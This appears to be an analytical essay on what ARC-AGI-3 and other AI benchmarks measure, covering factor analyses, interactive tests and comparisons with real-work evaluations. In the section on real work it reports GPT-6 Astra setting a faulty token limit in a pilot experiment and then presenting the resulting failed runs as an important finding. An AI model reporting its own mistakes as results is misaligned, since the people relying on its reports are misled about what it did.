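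Model size could also produce a general factor without any general ability. Suppose two skills are related only because both improve as models get bigger. If each correlates .80 with size, they will correlate .64 with each other. Kearns found an average correlation of .64 among 19 language and reasoning tasks on a public leaderboard of open models. After removing the effect of parameter count, the average was still .48, but it would have been about zero if size were the whole explanation.

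In the simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and parameter count explained 47% of the differences in models' scores on that factor. When Kearns fitted an analysis that included size and allowed for scores levelling off near 0% and 100%, the dominant factor split into two, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance. A version that allowed for levelling off but ignored size gave almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the single dominant factor seems to have come more from the levelling off than from size.

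Another result in the thesis suggests that the factors reflect more than model size. Kearns left out each task in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it, first from the other tasks and then from parameter count alone. The predictions from parameter count had larger errors on all 19 tasks.

Related models share more than parameter count, though. Many open models are retrained versions of the same few base models, so they have most of their training data in common even if their sizes differ. The developers of the leading closed models don't publish parameter counts, so outside researchers can't make even the simple correction for size for the models at the top of the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

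A general factor can be meaningful even if its correlations have a common cause. If larger training runs make models better at nearly everything, scale is a cause of general capability. But the correlations then hold only for models that developers train broadly. A small network built for grid games, like StochasticGoose, can do well on one test without improving on any other. None of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used was interactive, so their results don't show how closely ARC-AGI-3 is related to the general factor they found.

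### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026) is the most thorough study of whether AI tests agree as they should. The researchers ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 testing capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 testing safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the scores barely separated the models and four because the results depended too much on answer formatting.

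Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. To confirm this with individual questions, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers for each pair of benchmarks and predicted which were correct, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. They measured how often they gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one. Separate scores improved this by 1.1 percentage points for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark and by 1.6 points for two reasoning benchmarks, so distinguishing reasoning from knowledge didn't help.

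The method can detect a difference when there is one. Some safety benchmarks check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others check whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, separate scores improved the predictions by 6.2 points.

Agreement between benchmarks depended more on answer format than on the concept tested. Two benchmarks tended to agree if both used multiple choice, or if another language model marked the answers on both. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format had twice as strong an effect on agreement as a shared concept (.275 against .138). When the researchers divided formats only into those marked by a language model and all others, the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

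BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, also seems to be mislabeled, since its accuracy scores agree more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. A low ARC-AGI-3 score is ambiguous in a similar way, since a model may fail because it learns slowly or because it has lost its notes.

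Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing benchmarks. If one broad ability drives most results, it could hide smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge. They also left out every test with more than one turn to save computation, so the study provides no direct evidence on interactive tests. Still, the strong effect of format suggests that ARC-AGI-3 might agree with other grid games only because they all use grids.

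Researchers could separate the two explanations by crossing the format with the ability:

| | Rules hidden, player must act | All evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Grids | ARC-AGI-3 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Text | DiG-bench | Written reasoning questions |

If ARC-AGI-3's ranking of models is closer to DiG-bench's than to ARC-AGI-2's, ARC-AGI-3 probably measures something about learning by acting. The opposite result would suggest that handling grids matters more.

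### Other interactive tests

#### AI GameStore

Ying and colleagues built AI GameStore from a pool of 7,500 games on the Apple App Store and Steam. They kept popular, highly rated games that a player could understand within a few minutes and a programmer could rebuild simply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new versions of 100 of them, and people played these versions and asked for corrections.

The best model's score, 8.5% of the human median, is a geometric mean, which very low results pull down sharply. The researchers counted any result below 1% as 1%. A model that scored 1% on 35 games and 27% on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of 8.5% but an ordinary average of about 18%. Both are far below human performance, but they give quite different impressions of the gap.

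AI GameStore's results broadly agree with the early ARC-AGI-3 results, in that models that were good at many other things did badly on both tests. They provide little evidence on whether the two tests rank models in the same order, because the differences between AI GameStore's top six models were not statistically significant. The tests also measure somewhat different abilities, because AI GameStore gives players a description of each game and often requires them to time their moves.

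#### Interactive Benchmarks

In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask useful questions. In one task, the model reads a short, puzzling story and has 20 turns to discover the hidden explanation. On each turn it can propose a solution or ask a question, which another model answers with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". None of the six models solved any of the 46 puzzles without asking questions. With questions, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4%, GPT-5 mini 17.4% and Qwen3-max 4.3%. The gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini is six puzzles, which could easily be due to chance.

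In another task, the model has to reproduce a web page from a vague description. It writes a version, asks one yes-or-no question about how that version differs from the target, and tries again. GPT-5 mini came first with 57.6 points, and Gemini 3 Flash came third with 55.5. But GPT-5 mini scored 54.6 with a single round, and no model gained more than 3.9 points from 20 rounds. Although the task is interactive, most of the score therefore reflects how well a model writes web pages.

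The set also includes poker, a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, and mathematics problems in which the model can check intermediate steps with a judge. In poker and the cooperation game, a model's result depends on its opponents as well as its own play, so scores from different tournaments are hard to compare.

#### Newer models and newer formats

Neither study includes GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 or any later model, so the low scores they report don't describe current systems. More recent evidence comes from the strategy card game *Slay the Spire*. Within six months, the best models went from struggling with the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best minimal-interface score on ARC-AGI-3 also rose steeply over a similar period. These parallel gains are weak convergent evidence, because any two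 abilities that improved during 2026 would show the same pattern. Comparing models released at about the same time would give better evidence.

A test with a new format may also measure an ability that existing tests already cover. In *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026), 12 models wrote fill-in-the-blank paragraphs that had to stay true when filled with words from different fields, then graded each other's work. The results correlated .98 with GPQA Diamond, a conventional set of expert-written science questions. The 12 models varied widely in strength, which makes high correlations more likely, but researchers evidently learned little about the models' ranking from the game that they could not have learned from GPQA Diamond. No comparably complete table of correlations exists for ARC-AGI-3.

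### The puzzle of July 2026

By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an open problem about networks that dates from the 1970s. It also scored 7.8% on a set of small puzzle games. This combination would be very unusual in a person. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the score "scandalously bad and scandalously good". It was far below human performance, but about 18 times the 0.43% that ARC Prize had reported for GPT-5.5.

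One explanation for the low score is that the games require a distinct ability. A mathematical problem states its premises, and a model can abandon failed proofs without penalty. In a game with hidden rules, the model has to find the premises by acting, and every failed attempt lowers its score. If so, the low score is good discriminant evidence, because it shows that ARC-AGI-3 measures something that mathematics tests don't.

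The other reading is that the model did poorly because the harness deleted its private reasoning. In support, OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol could play other games, including *Pokémon FireRed* and *Slay the Spire*. The model also completed a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after its training data ended.

These games are less like ARC-AGI-3 than they seem. People have written many guides to *Pokémon FireRed*, and the cards in *Slay the Spire* and its sequel have their effects written on them. GPT-5.6 Sol's success shows that it could plan and act over a long game, but not that it could discover unstated rules efficiently.

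Later results support parts of both readings. Better memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, so the test settings explain much of its poor result. But a model that had solved a famous problem still scored about ten points below the average human tester, by OpenAI's own estimate.

GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in September through an interface that still discarded private reasoning, so this improvement must come mostly from the model. Broader measures rose much less. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI reports a rise from 65.7% to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs.

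The contrast could mean that learning hidden rules is a separate ability that improved unusually fast. It could also come partly from the ARC-AGI-3 scoring rules. A model that needs slightly more than five times as many actions as a human on every first level scores zero, because the cut-off stops it. A model that needs 1.25 times as many on every level scores 64%. A moderate improvement in play can therefore raise the ARC-AGI-3 score by a large amount but might add only a few points on another test.

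A proof and an average score also measure different things. One proved conjecture shows the best a model can do, possibly after many attempts, while ARC-AGI-3 averages a single attempt at each of 55 games. A model that is usually unreliable could therefore prove a conjecture and still score low on ARC-AGI-3.

By November, the leading models were very strong at mathematics and scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-3 when using their own memory features. The split between mathematics and games has therefore disappeared, at least when models use those features. It may have been a real weakness in July, but it was temporary and does not establish a lasting boundary between the two abilities. Smaller splits remain elsewhere. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

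### Evidence from real work

Nobody appears to have published a study that tests whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict how well models learn or perform real work. The available evidence is separate results for a few models that have taken both kinds of test.

The most detailed evidence about real work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tried to automate its own jobs. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks that staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or returned every piece of work.

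In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a wrong theory about a cause usually soon leads to a failed move. The experiment gave no such feedback, so GPT-6 Astra would have had to check its own set-up to find the mistake.

Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. This fits ARC Prize's warning that its games have closed-ended goals. A model that scores 99.9% on such games can still be poor at deciding what a good result would be.

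However, Epoch's results don't show that ARC-AGI-3 scores are uninformative. Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, so models fail the remaining tasks partly because of how the tasks were selected. Meeting 65% of the requirements may also be a big improvement on earlier models' results. A test can predict which models do better at work even if none of them is good enough to replace an employee.

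In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two models named in the title, which lead Epoch's index. GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, so a model can get a perfect score on these games and still fall short at ordinary research work.

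ARC-AGI-3 can also be compared with GDPx, a test that the industry analysts SemiAnalysis built with 14 specialist partners. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra also scores higher than Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, but lower through the minimal interface. With only two models, any test has an even chance of matching the order by luck, so GDPx can't show which condition better predicts performance at real work.

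Even a full comparison of the six models in an Epoch exercise would provide little evidence. With six independent models, a correlation must exceed about .81 to be statistically significant. The leading models' adapter scores also differ too little to predict much.

### A study that would settle the question

A useful study would need at least 30 models from many developers, including plenty from the middle of the scale. Researchers would run each model on ARC-AGI-3 with both harnesses, on a text test with hidden rules, and on a range of ordinary benchmarks. They would publish their predictions before collecting the work results.

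The work should be new to every model. For example, the researchers could create an accounting system for an imaginary company with several undocumented rules, such as which manager has to approve a refund. Each model would process 50 cases in a row and receive the kind of feedback a new employee would get. The main measure would be the number of mistakes each model made before reaching a standard set in advance. Other jobs could involve a laboratory instrument or a warehouse, so that the results don't depend on one kind of office work. People without relevant experience should do the same jobs.

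The researchers would then check how much adding ARC-AGI-3 improves on predictions from the ordinary benchmarks alone. The gain could be small, like the additional 5% of the variance in school grades that MicroDYN typically explains. With thirty models, an increase from 60% to 65% of the variance explained would just miss statistical significance, and related models would make the effective sample smaller. A gain as large as the one in the invented table would be easy to detect.

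The researchers should also predict the results of each developer's models using only data from other developers' models. If the predictions worked only when the data included closely related models, they would probably reflect similarities from shared training.

Correlations would not show whether a high score reflects general capability or practice, because a developer can raise a game score by training for it. Researchers could test this by training one copy of an open model on thousands of games with hidden rules and giving another copy the same amount of training on unrelated material. Both copies would then take ARC-AGI-3 and learn the new jobs. If the game-trained copy did much better on ARC-AGI-3 but no better at the jobs, a high score could come from practice at games alone. If the game-trained copy also learned the jobs faster, that would be stronger evidence for the link to general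 capability than any correlation across existing models.
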